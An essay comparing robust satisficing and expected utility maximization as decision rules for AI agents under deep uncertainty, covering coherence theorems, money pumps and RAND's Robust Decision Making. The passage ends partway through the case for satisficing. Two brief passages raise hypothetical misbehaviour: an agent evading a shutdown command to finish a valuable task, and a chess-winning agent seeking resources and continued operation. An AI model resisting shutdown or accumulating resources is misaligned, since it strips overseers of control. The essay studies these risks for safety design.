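# Robust satisficing versus expected value maximization for advanced AI agents

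## Choosing when the probabilities are not known

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task by choosing its own actions, often over many steps and with little human supervision. The results of those actions usually depend on facts the agent does not know, such as next year's rainfall or another agent's intentions. Decision theory, a subject in philosophy, economics and statistics, is the study of how to choose without knowing such facts.

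The best-known theory of how to choose under uncertainty is expected utility maximization. The agent assigns a probability to every possibility and a number, called a utility, to every outcome, then picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, and imprecise probabilities are one of four major challenges to it. The theory has also shaped engineering. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) notes that many researchers in AI and control theory design agents by writing the desired behaviour into an objective function, which the agent must then optimize in expectation.

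Robust satisficing, a rival approach, comes from policy analysts and engineers who had to plan for things like climate change and did not trust any single set of probabilities. They recommend choosing the option that stays good enough over the widest range of scenarios or probability assignments. Nearly all of their work concerns human planners, so applying it to AI agents is an extrapolation. A middle way is to build an agent that maximizes expected utility but values each further unit of money or computing power less than the one before.

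### A table of plans and scenarios

Decision theorists usually start from a table in which each row is an option, each column is one way the relevant facts could be, and each cell gives the outcome of that option in that case. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, points out that much work comes before this table, because someone must first identify all the options worth considering and every contingency that matters.

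Suppose an AI agent is planning a city's water supply. Plan A enlarges one big reservoir, Plan B pumps water from several rivers, and Plan C relies on rationing and small local tanks. The agent scores each plan from 0 to 100 by how well it would serve the city in each of four scenarios. The column headings show the agent's best-guess probability for each scenario. All the numbers are invented.

| Plan | Ordinary rainfall (0.7) | Long drought (0.1) | Polluted main river (0.1) | Long power cut (0.1) | Expected value | Worst score | Largest regret |
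|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 75 | 10 | 45 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 55 | 5 | 61 | 5 | 35 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The expected utility of an option *a* is the sum, over all scenarios *s*, of p(s) × u(a, s), where p(s) is the probability of the scenario and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome. Here the city cares about the score itself, so utility equals value and expected utility is the same as expected value. For plan A it is 0.7 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 75. It is 61 for plan B and 40 for plan C, so an expected value maximizer chooses A.

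To test how much the comparison depends on the figure of 0.7, let p be the probability of ordinary rainfall and let the other three scenarios share the rest equally. Plan A then has an expected value of 100p + 50(1 − p)/3, and plan B has 70p + 40(1 − p). A beats B only when p exceeds 7/16, or about 0.44. The gap between 0.44 and 0.7 is a comfortable margin if the 0.7 comes from a century of records in a stable climate, but it means little if the agent produced the figure because the formula needed a number.

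### From known probabilities to deep uncertainty

Luce and Raiffa's classic 1957 scheme classifies decisions by how much is known about the outcomes of each action. Under certainty, each action leads to one known outcome. Under risk, each action has several possible outcomes with known probabilities. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown or not meaningful.

Later writers have divided that last category further. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) use four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. At Level 1, people admit they are not certain but see no need to measure the doubt, as with mail delivery. Level 2 uncertainty fits a probability model, as when choosing a line in a supermarket. At Level 3, a planner can describe a few plausible futures but cannot attach probabilities to them. An everyday response to this kind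 of uncertainty is to leave an umbrella in the trunk of the car. Level 4, which they call deep uncertainty, covers situations with many plausible futures, where analysts struggle even to specify a model (4a), and situations where people know only that they do not know (4b).

Publications define "deep" uncertainty differently. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes an encyclopedia definition that calls uncertainty deep when one can list several plausible alternatives but cannot rank them by likelihood. On that definition, the water agent faces deep uncertainty as soon as it gives up its four probabilities. This wider usage is more convenient for comparing decision rules, because the rules start to differ at exactly the point where the agent gives up those probabilities. Some definitions also include disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Mogensen and Thorstad leave that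 out to focus on uncertainty about the facts, and so does the water example.

Philosophers and economists call the bottom rung of the ladder unawareness. The agent has failed to conceive of some relevant state of the world, option or outcome, so the table is missing a row or a column. Marchau and colleagues give the Channel Tunnel as a cautionary case. Most forecasts of passenger numbers left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators would make in response. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still did not carry the predicted traffic. Better probabilities for the futures the forecasters had considered would not have helped much, because what happened was not among them.

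### Rules that use no probabilities

Some rules use the scores in the table without the probabilities. The oldest is maximin. Herbert Simon, an economist, described it in his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. The agent assumes that the worst possible outcome will follow whatever it chooses, so it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst scores of the three plans are 10, 5 and 40, so a maximin agent chooses C. This gives up 60 points in the scenario the agent had thought most likely. The agent would still choose C if C scored only 11 in every scenario, because 11 is higher than the worst score of either other plan. Maximin is usually criticized, fairly, for letting a single bad score decide the choice regardless of the plan's other scores.

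Minimax regret is less pessimistic. The regret of a plan in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score any plan would have reached there. Under ordinary rainfall the best score is 100, so plan B has a regret of 30 and plan C a regret of 60. Across all scenarios, the largest regrets are 45 for A, 35 for B and 60 for C, so an agent that minimizes its largest regret chooses B.

Satisficing also requires a target, the level of performance that counts as good enough. Suppose the city needs a score of 50. Plan B reaches it in three of the four scenarios, plan A in one and plan C in none, so a robust satisficer chooses B. If the target is lowered to 40, plan C reaches it in every scenario, so the satisficer chooses C. If it is raised above 70, only plan A can reach it, and only under ordinary rainfall, so the satisficer chooses A. The choice therefore depends on the target, which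 someone has to set because neither the table nor the rule provides it.

Sometimes the target comes from the outside world. Helgeson describes a stylized study of the reservoirs that serve metropolitan Boston, in which the target was 95% reliability, meaning a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any given year. The analysts worked backwards from that figure to the combinations of temperature and rainfall under which the existing system would fall short. This left them with only two states to consider, in effect "too dry" and "wet enough", and climate scientists can make more credible claims about two broad states than about hundreds of fine ones. But the analysts lost detail, because "too dry" lumps together years of slight and severe shortage. In other applications the target has a weaker basis. Mogensen and Thorstad looked at Robust Decision Making, a method from the RAND Corporation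 in which the goal is often small regret across many futures, and found no guidance on how small the regret should be. Presumably the decision-makers set the threshold themselves.

In the water example, plan B reaches the target of 50 in every scenario where plan A does and in two others, so B is at least as likely as A to reach it whatever the probabilities are. This comparison therefore doesn't assume that the scenarios are equally probable. In general, though, counting scenarios may tacitly make that assumption, which is a serious worry.

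None of these rules protects an agent against a scenario it has not listed. Suppose the water agent had never thought of a long power cut. Plan B would then reach the target of 50 in every listed scenario, with the best worst score (55) and the smallest maximum regret (30), so the agent would choose it under maximin, minimax regret or satisficing. If a long power cut then stopped the pumps, the plan would score 5. Mogensen and Thorstad mention the possible reply that options which hold up across the known scenarios are also more likely to avoid catastrophe in the unknown ones, but say they are unsure whether to endorse it. The reply seems to hold only if the unforeseen scenarios resemble the foreseen ones, which nobody can check in advance.

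### Sets of admissible probabilities

Discarding every probability is often too drastic, because the agent may still be able to rule some out. The water agent may have no good reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.6 as the probability of ordinary rainfall, but excellent reason to reject 0.01. Philosophers represent this state of mind with the set of probability assignments that the evidence does not rule out, instead of a single assignment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares this set to a committee in which each assignment represents one member's opinions and the committee as a whole represents the agent's beliefs.

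An agent can hold a set of this kind without being confused. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that declining to name a number can rest on "a very clear and cool judgement" that any precise figure would be unwarranted and arbitrary (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). An agent with unlimited computing power could be in the same position, because computation does not create evidence.

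Suppose the evidence allows any probability of ordinary rainfall from 0.3 to 0.8, with the other scenarios again sharing the rest equally. An expected value maximizer then has no single best plan, because B has the highest expected value when the probability is below 7/16 and A has the highest when it is above. The agent could instead apply maximin to the expected values, choosing the plan whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. The lowest values are about 41.7 for A and 49 for B, both at a probability of 0.3, and 40 for C, whose expected value is the same throughout the range. The agent would therefore choose B.

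A robust satisficer with a target expected value of 50 chooses the plan that reaches it over the widest part of the probability range. Plan B reaches the target at probabilities from one third upwards, plan A from 0.4 upwards, and plan C at none. So B is again the choice, although A is the best plan over most of the range, from 7/16 to 0.8. An agent that cares about robustness still has to decide whether it wants a plan that is good enough at most admissible probabilities or one that is best at most of them.

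Info-gap theory, another method in this family, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate could be before a plan misses its target.

### Simon's satisficing and Slote's

A second complication is that writers use "satisficing" to mean different things. Simon was thinking about limited minds. He argued that the classical rules require a chooser to attach definite payoffs to every outcome and rank all of them consistently, and that some also require probabilities. He saw no evidence that people facing complex choices perform such computations. So he proposed a simpler procedure, in which the chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and searches for an option that leads only to satisfactory ones.

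Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but Simon pointed out that the offers may come one at a time, and he may have to accept or refuse each before hearing the next. Searching for an acceptable option can also greatly reduce the number of possibilities to examine. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 legal variations. By looking only for lines that lead to clearly won positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two test positions.

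A satisficer and someone who optimizes the search itself may stop at the same offer, but Schmidtz's *Rationality Within Reason* (1992) explains why they follow different rules. The optimizer multiplies the probability of finding something better by the utility of finding it, subtracts the utility lost by searching, and stops when the result falls below zero. The satisficer needs none of these figures, and stops because the current offer is good enough.

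Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, defended a more radical view. Simon's satisficer does not search for the best option, but takes the better of two acceptable options when both are available. Slote argued that it can be rational to turn the better one down. For example, someone who is neither hungry nor full might decline a free snack they would enjoy. A fairy-tale hero granted one wish might ask for enough money to live comfortably, and say no when asked whether he would like more. An obvious objection is that such people are secretly maximizing. The hero may fear that too much wealth would corrupt him, for instance, in which case the smaller sum is best for him. Slote agreed that this happens in some cases but denied that it must happen in all of them.

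Robust satisficing does not fit neatly under either heading. Mogensen and Thorstad note that it compares options that are all known at once, as in Slote's cases, so Simon's reasons for stopping a search early cannot justify it. But a robust satisficer need not accept Slote's more contentious claim. Suppose the target were 40 and a plan D scored 45 in every scenario. Plans C and D would be equally robust, but D would be plainly better. Slote's view would seem to allow the agent to choose C anyway. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that one can require a rational choice to reach the target robustly, then use other grounds, such as D's better score in every scenario, to choose among the options that do.

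The difference matters for an advanced AI agent, though applying it to one is again an extrapolation from work on human choosers. Simon's reason for satisficing weakens as computers get faster, but it does not vanish, because exact maximization is intractable outside very restricted classes of problem, as Ortega and colleagues stress. Faster computers do not weaken the argument from missing evidence. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) surveyed more than sixty years of research in *Satisficing* and similarly found that satisficing is typically inferior to optimizing when the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective when they are not.

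### What it means for an AI agent to have such a design

In the simplest case, the decision rule is written explicitly into the program. The agent builds something like the water table, and a planning routine computes an average or checks each plan against a target. Ortega and colleagues give a small example of checking against a target, in which the agent draws candidate policies at random until one passes a test based on an aspiration level. Engineers can read this kind of rule in the code and change the target by editing a number.

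An agent whose behaviour comes from training may contain no such routine. Calling it a maximizer or a robust satisficer is then a claim about how it would choose across a wide range of cases. Training it to maximize average reward does not necessarily make it a maximizer, because the rule that best describes the finished agent can differ from the objective the engineers optimized.

An agent's behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of its decision rule. Ortega and colleagues note that for any policy, one can construct an objective that the policy optimizes. If the water agent chooses plan B, it could be a satisficer with a target of 50, an agent that minimizes its largest regret, or an expected value maximizer that puts the chance of ordinary rainfall below 7/16. To tell these apart, an observer would have to change the problem and see what the agent chooses. For example, lowering the city's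 requirement to 40 would move the satisficer to plan C but leave the other two at plan B.

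## The case for maximizing expected utility

The case for maximizing expected utility rests mainly on a family of theorems. They show that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. Many people find these conditions hard to reject, and none of them assumes that an agent should care about averages.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. To say that the agent prefers one lottery to another means only that it would choose the first if offered both. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, lists four axioms:

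- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it would give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and would keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
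- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third lottery C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

Any agent that satisfies all four axioms acts as if it had given each outcome a utility and always chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. The utilities are unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales.

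An example shows where the averaging comes from. Suppose the best outcome for a city is a full water supply, with utility 1, the worst is dry taps, with utility 0, and rationing lies between them. Continuity implies that the agent is indifferent between certain rationing and some gamble between a full supply and dry taps. If that gamble has a 0.8 chance of a full supply, then rationing has a utility of 0.8. Now take a plan with an even chance of a full supply or rationing. Independence implies that replacing the rationing with the equivalent gamble leaves the plan equally good. The plan is therefore as good as a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 chance of a full supply, and 0.9 is also its expected utility. Every plan reduces in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers a higher chance to a lower one.

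The axioms of expected utility theory apply to single choices, which addresses the common complaint that averages matter only to someone who will face the same choice many times. They also allow caution about money, because each extra dollar may add less utility than the one before.

### Savage's agent without given probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave their agent probabilities. An agent facing deep uncertainty has none, so a 1954 theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage is more relevant to it. Savage replaced lotteries with acts, which assign an outcome to each state of the world, like a row in the water table. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give the example of a shop that can refund a customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product back to inspect it. The best act depends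 on whether the product is faulty and whether the customer is telling the truth.

Savage proved that if an agent's ranking of acts satisfies his postulates, it matches a ranking by expected utility for some probability assignment and utility function. The probabilities are derived from the agent's preferences. Suppose the water agent can choose between a prize if rainfall is ordinary and the same prize if it draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If it is indifferent when 70 of the balls are red, its probability for ordinary rainfall is 0.7, even if it has never calculated that number.

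So an agent cannot avoid the theory by declining to name probabilities. Either its choices fit some probability assignment or they violate one of the postulates. Robust satisficing can violate independence. Suppose again that the evidence allows any probability of ordinary rainfall from 0.3 to 0.8, and that the agent wants an expected score of at least 50. Ticket X gives 100 points if rainfall is ordinary, and ticket Y gives 100 points if it is not. X reaches the target at probabilities from 0.5 to 0.8 and Y from 0.3 to 0.5, so the agent prefers X to Y. But it prefers a fair coin toss between the two tickets to X, because the toss has an expected score of 50 at every probability. This violates independence, which implies that a mixture of X with something worse cannot be better than X.

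The satisficer's obvious defence is that the toss removes all dependence on a probability it does not know. A maximizer would answer that the agent must still end up with either X or Y, and that neither is better than X by the agent's own ranking. I find it hard to see a neutral way to settle this.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems constrain only the form of an agent's preferences. An agent that wants the reservoirs to run dry, and gives ordinary rainfall a probability of 0.001 after a century of wet years, can satisfy every axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes its subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside questions about which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize expected utility theory for this limitation,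 arguing that it gives no guidance on questions such as how to value animal lives or when a democracy may trade equality for efficiency.

Philosophers also disagree about how much the theorems justify. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* presents them as the most compelling arguments for maximizing, because they derive the rule from minimal and plausible constraints. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that the theorems cannot serve as the foundations of decision theory. An agent can act as if it had particular probabilities, such as the water agent's 0.7, without having good reason to rely on them.

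### A money pump

Another way to defend the axioms is to show that a trader can lead an agent that violates them into a certain loss. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. Suppose an agent distrusts all probabilities and prefers whichever of two contracts pays more in most scenarios. It can hold one of these three:

| Contract | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
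| P | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| Q | $200 | $300 | $100 |
| R | $100 | $200 | $300 |

The agent starts with P. A trader offers R in exchange for P and $1, and the agent accepts because R pays $100 more than P in scenarios 2 and 3. The trader then offers Q in exchange for R and another $1, and the agent accepts because Q pays more in scenarios 1 and 2. Finally, the trader offers P in exchange for Q and a third dollar, and the agent accepts because P pays more in scenarios 1 and 3. The agent now holds the contract it started with and is $3 poorer in every scenario, and nothing in its rule prevents the trader from repeating the cycle.

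The agent's preferences run in a circle, which violates transitivity. An expected value maximizer cannot be exploited this way, because it gives each contract a single number. A robust satisficer that counts the scenarios in which a contract pays at least $200 also gives each contract a single number, so it is safe for the same reason. This pump therefore exploits some rules that compare options scenario by scenario, but not robust satisficing with a fixed target. Pumps that target violations of independence are a greater threat to robust satisficing, because they exploit agents that change their plans partway through.

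### Broome's advice for climate policy

In the 2012 book *Climate Matters*, which Bradley and Steele (2015) quote in *Making Climate Decisions*, the philosopher John Broome argued that a lack of firm probabilities is no reason to abandon expected value. His advice is to "do your best with probabilities and values".

In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, Broome (2013) gives a practical reason for maximizing expected utility. Climate scientists tend to report what is likely, but an unlikely outcome can matter more if it is bad enough, which is why people buy fire extinguishers. His example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if greenhouse gas concentrations doubled from their pre-industrial level and stayed there. Most estimates put the most likely value between one and three degrees Celsius, but more than half of the published distributions gave warming of more than 6.7 degrees a probability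 above 5%. A planner who prepared only for the most likely value would ignore that possibility.

In Broome's expected-value calculation, the worst case of climate change does not automatically outweigh the likely one. He cites World Health Organization reports that the likely case will kill tens of millions of people. A catastrophe that would kill billions but has a one in a hundred chance of happening also has an expected death toll in the tens of millions. It would dominate the calculation only if it were far worse in some other way, such as by preventing future generations from existing, and philosophers disagree about whether that is bad. Calculating expected value shows that the policy depends on this moral judgement, though it does not settle the disagreement.

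He thinks the only sound way to justify the theory itself is to support its axioms one by one. He admits that there are genuine reasons for doubt, but judges the theory "nearer to the truth than the alternatives".

Someone who accepts the advice still has to find the probabilities. Bradley and Steele describe two strategies, which are to deliberate further in the hope that opinions converge, or to combine the conflicting opinions by voting or averaging. If the water agent gives equal weight to every probability of ordinary rainfall from 0.3 to 0.8, the average is 0.55. Plan A then has an expected value of 62.5 and plan B has 56.5, so the agent enlarges the reservoir.

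The usual worry, as Mogensen and Thorstad put it, is that the best plan under the agent's best-guess probabilities may be catastrophic in expectation under other probabilities that the evidence also allows. Averaging across these probabilities with equal weights partly meets this worry, because a catastrophic expectation under some of them still counts in the average. But the evidence may not support equal weights. The maximizer's best reply is probably that the agent has to act on some basis, and that explicit weights can at least be criticized and revised.

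### What the rule gives an AI designer

An agent that maximizes expected utility can rank any set of options, provided it has the probabilities and utilities. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that such an agent chooses from a fixed ranking, whatever the alternatives are.

Minimax regret lacks this stability. Suppose someone adds a plan D to the water table, which scores 60 in a long power cut and 0 in every other scenario. Plan B's regret in a power cut rises from 35 to 55, while plan A's largest regret remains 45. Adding D therefore makes the agent switch from B to A, even though it would not choose D. A satisficer that sets its target in terms of regret has the same problem, but one with a fixed target avoids it.

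The rule also lets an agent calculate how much information is worth. With its original probabilities, the water agent expects 75 points from plan A. A perfect forecast would let it choose A before ordinary rainfall, B before a drought or pollution, and C before a power cut. Its expected score would then be 0.7 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 55 + 0.1 × 40 = 85.5, so the forecast is worth up to 10.5 points. A cruder forecast that revealed only whether rainfall would be ordinary would be worth 7. Neither forecast would be worth anything to a satisficer that counts the scenarios in which it scores at least 50, because plan B already reaches 50 in three scenarios and no plan reaches it in a power cut.

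Estimating the value of information helps an agent decide when to wait. Bradley and Steele give the example of a town that can build a low sea wall now and raise it later if necessary. If waiting has no downside, this is clearly the best option, but it usually has one. A maximizer can weigh that downside against the expected benefit of knowing more.

The same reasoning can make an AI agent consult people. In the assistance game, which Benavoli and colleagues adopt from earlier researchers, a robot tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human wants. Suppose it thinks an action has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Deferring to a human who will allow the action only when it is good has an expected value of 6. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot in their version of the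 game always stays under the supervision of a fully rational human. If the human makes mistakes, the robot will stay under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the human wants.

Finally, the rule puts all stakes on one scale, so an agent can compare a small chance of disaster with a near-certain inconvenience without a special rule for emergencies. Designers may not always want this, because evading a shutdown command can have the higher expected utility if it lets the agent finish a sufficiently valuable task. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. This priority violates continuity, and no ordinary utility function can represent it.

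### Will advanced AI maximize expected utility anyway?

Some writers on AI safety make the stronger claim that sufficiently advanced AI will act like an expected utility maximizer whatever its designers intend. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested an argument of this kind in 2008, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* introduces the idea and sets out to give reasons, beyond academic habit and mathematical convenience, for thinking about good decisions in terms of expected utility.

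Bales reconstructs the argument from three premises and rejects all of them. The first is that any agent violating one of the four axioms is open to a money pump. The second is that advanced AI will not be open to money pumps, because developers will put great effort into making it competent. If both are true, the theorem implies that advanced AI would act as if maximizing expected utility. The third premise explains why this conclusion matters: knowing it would help people predict what the AI will do.

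#### Does every violation expose an agent to a money pump?

Bales accepts that philosophers have produced money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds none for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and will pay the same to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1% or anything smaller. This looks odd, but the agent does not suffer a guaranteed loss, because each penny buys a real reduction in risk.

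It is also unclear whether advanced AI would avoid violating continuity. An AI that gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people would pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of it, however small. Bales suggests that theorists could either drop continuity and use a more permissive model, or keep it as a simplifying assumption. Theorists who keep it can still use expected utility theory to model AI, but they can no longer say that the threat of exploitation forces an agent to obey the theory.

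#### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Developers, market competition and AI-assisted research will push AI systems to become more competent. Bales grants that this pressure should make them less exploitable, but doubts that it will remove every violation. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences like those of the agent with the three contracts. Presumably this weakness rarely does them much harm, or voting has other benefits.

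The protection is also limited. Someone can still exploit an agent with perfectly consistent preferences by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the stock market. And a money pump works only if a trader knows about the flaw in an agent's preferences, wants to exploit it and can supply the right offers. I would put more weight on this second point for humans than for AI because, as Bales himself notes, an adversary might gain access to an AI's source code, which would make its flaws easier to find.

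Removing violations also has drawbacks. It takes effort that could go into other abilities, such as financial reasoning. Exact maximization is also intractable, though a coarser description of the world or an approximation can reduce this problem. A subtler problem arises when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences must drop one of these. If it drops the preference for C over A, it might give up resources to get A instead of C, an outcome the first AI considers worse.

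Bales thinks the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh its benefits. That leaves the weaker prediction that competitive pressure will push AI closer to expected utility maximization, especially in situations it faces often or where exploitation is a serious risk.

#### Would the conclusion predict anything?

The third premise fails because, as Ortega and colleagues pointed out, some objective can be found to fit any behaviour. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Its preferences seem circular, but an observer can say that it values a banana most at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it has maximized its utility.

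The claim is informative only when combined with plausible limits on the utility function. These limits might come from evidence about current training methods or from an argument that successful agents tend to have simple goals. For example, an agent that gains one unit of utility for every chess game won, anywhere and at any time, would have reason to acquire resources and stay in operation, but most of that prediction comes from the assumption about its goal. Bales concludes that studying which goals AI systems are likely to have may often be more useful than refining the formal model, and recommends using several models together.

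Tarsney is also sceptical of the argument from exploitation, but assumes expected utility maximization when analysing whether AI agents will seek power, because it is the field's standard assumption about instrumental rationality. These positions are compatible, since expected utility maximization can be a useful model of AI agents even if they won't inevitably conform to it.

### Must a rational agent comply?

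Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further than Bales by denying that even an ideally rational agent must satisfy the axioms. They object mainly to completeness. An agent might have no preference between two options because they serve values it cannot weigh against each other, such as political freedom and material security.

The standard money pump against an agent with incomplete preferences starts with the agent holding option A plus $1, which it prefers to A alone. It has no preference between B and either of these. A trader offers B for A plus $1, then A for B. The agent has no reason to refuse either trade, but after both it has lost a dollar. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that the agent can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A plus $1, it will not accept A alone, so it keeps B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a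 later paper by Petersen formalized this defence, and they conclude that a rational agent need not be representable as an expected utility maximizer.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who developed the most extensive set of money-pump arguments, blocks this escape with the principle that a rational choice should depend only on what the agent can still bring about, not on offers it has already declined. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the escape is a reason to doubt the principle. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour, whatever goes on inside it. This view has some merit, since an agent that keeps B when offered A looks the same as one that prefers B to A. An observer could tell them apart only by running the agent again with a different history of offers.

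If completeness is optional, designers can choose to leave it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an AI assistant that has complete preferences within each task but none between different sequences of tasks. It would work hard at whatever its user asked but have no incentive to steer the user towards easier requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept a single scale for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are usually willing to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort.

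## The case for robust satisficing

Most advocates of robust satisficing start from the objection already raised to Broome's advice, that the best plan under our best guess at the probabilities may be disastrous under other probabilities the evidence allows.

*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) gives an example from the 2008 financial crisis. Sellers of bundled sub-prime debt presented it as a high-quality asset by assuming that one borrower's default did not make another's more likely. Nobody knew how correlated the defaults were. Schwartz and colleagues suspect that the financial managers erred less by underestimating rare events than by pretending that those events had meaningful probabilities at all.

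A maximizer can reply that the sellers used bad probabilities and that a careful analyst would have allowed for linked defaults. The complaint therefore holds only where the evidence does not point to better probabilities. Long-term climate policy is plausibly such a case. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports likelihoods as ranges and grades its confidence separately, because decision-makers may do better to consider several futures than to optimize for one doubtful guess.

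### How Robust Decision Making works

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around 2000. Earlier scenario planners usually worked with two or three detailed stories about the future. RDM analysts instead run a computer simulation many times under different assumptions, then look for the conditions under which each plan does badly.

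An early application was Robalino and Lempert (2000), *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, which compares ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Economic theory suggests that a carbon tax is the most efficient policy unless markets fail. One possible failure is that early adopters of a new energy technology help everyone else by bringing down its price and showing how well it works, but are not paid for it. A subsidy could then be worth its cost, but nobody knew how large these benefits were.

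Robalino and Lempert built an agent-based model, which simulates many individual actors instead of an average one. The actors are producers who need energy and choose in each period among high-emission technologies such as coal, medium-emission ones such as natural gas, and low-emission ones such as renewables or new nuclear plants. They differ in how they weigh cost against performance and in how much they dislike risk. They learn about a new technology by consulting producers who have used it, and its cost can fall as more producers adopt it.

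The model compared three policies, each with rules for changing course:

- Tax only: a carbon tax starts at $100 per ton and rises by 5% a year, but returns to its starting level if the world economy shrinks.
- Subsidy only: the government pays 40% of the cost of low-emission technologies. The subsidy ends permanently once they hold more than half the market, or if they have not reached 20% after 15 years.
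- Combined: the government uses both.

The model has more than 40 parameters, and the evidence for many of their values is poor. Robalino and Lempert gave the uncertain ones plausible ranges instead of probabilities, then discarded combinations that conflicted with the historical record. For example, the model had to reproduce the energy market of 1995, and no technology could grow from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years. A search algorithm found 1,611 combinations that passed. Across these combinations, yearly carbon emissions in the coming century ranged from about 1 billion tons to more than 30 billion.

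Results that vary along so many dimensions are hard to interpret, so Robalino and Lempert used a statistical analysis to find which parameters most affected the market share of low-emission technologies in 2045. They settled on four: how fast costs fall with use, how much producers learn from each other, how much they dislike risk, and how widely their preferences differ. They added a fifth for the damage from climate change, then tested the policies on a grid of values for these five, holding all other parameters at their averages.

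They scored each policy by its regret, defined as the gap in the present value of world economic output from 1995 to 2045 between that policy and the best one at the same point on the grid. The tax alone did best when producers had similar preferences and learned little from each other, and when costs fell little. The combined policy did best when preferences varied more and the effects of learning and falling costs were larger. They found no case in which subsidies alone were a viable response to climate change.

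They then worked backwards to the probabilities that would justify each policy. A policymaker who gave odds of about 1 to 2 that the benefits of early adoption were important would already prefer the combined policy. This result is useful because people who disagree about the exact odds can still agree on the policy. But it is equally useful to an expected value maximizer, who also wants to know how far a probability can move before the best option changes.

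Finally, Robalino and Lempert searched the full range of parameters for points where the tax alone beat the combined policy, since the five-parameter grid might have missed some exceptions. Among roughly 5,000 points, the only new exceptions were cases with no learning, cases with little learning and identical preferences, and cases where the cost of energy had no effect on growth. At some other points, the results varied too much from run to run to tell which policy was better. They acknowledge that the search cannot prove that no other exceptions exist.

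The study is better evidence for exploring many scenarios than for any particular decision rule, and some RDM researchers would accept that. Helgeson observes that applied methods for deep uncertainty often have no discernible decision rule, and argues that their main contribution is to help people set up the decision well. Lempert and colleagues have written that RDM reduces a problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to consider and "does not determine the best strategy". But elsewhere Lempert recommends robustness and satisficing as particularly appropriate criteria under deep uncertainty. This recommendation matters more for an AI agent than for a human planner, though this is an extrapolation. An agent acting on its own has nobody to hand the trade-offs to, so it needs a rule that selects an option.

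### The argument from missing information

Schwartz and colleagues defend robust satisficing. Their main example is a student with offers from half a dozen colleges. The textbook method is to list everything that matters, weight each item, score every college on it and add up the results. But the weights are guesses, because a seventeen-year-old's interests may change. The scores are guesses too, because people are bad at predicting how an experience will feel, and nobody can foresee whether the student will get along with a roommate or whether the best biology professor will leave. Attaching probabilities to these guesses only adds more guesses.

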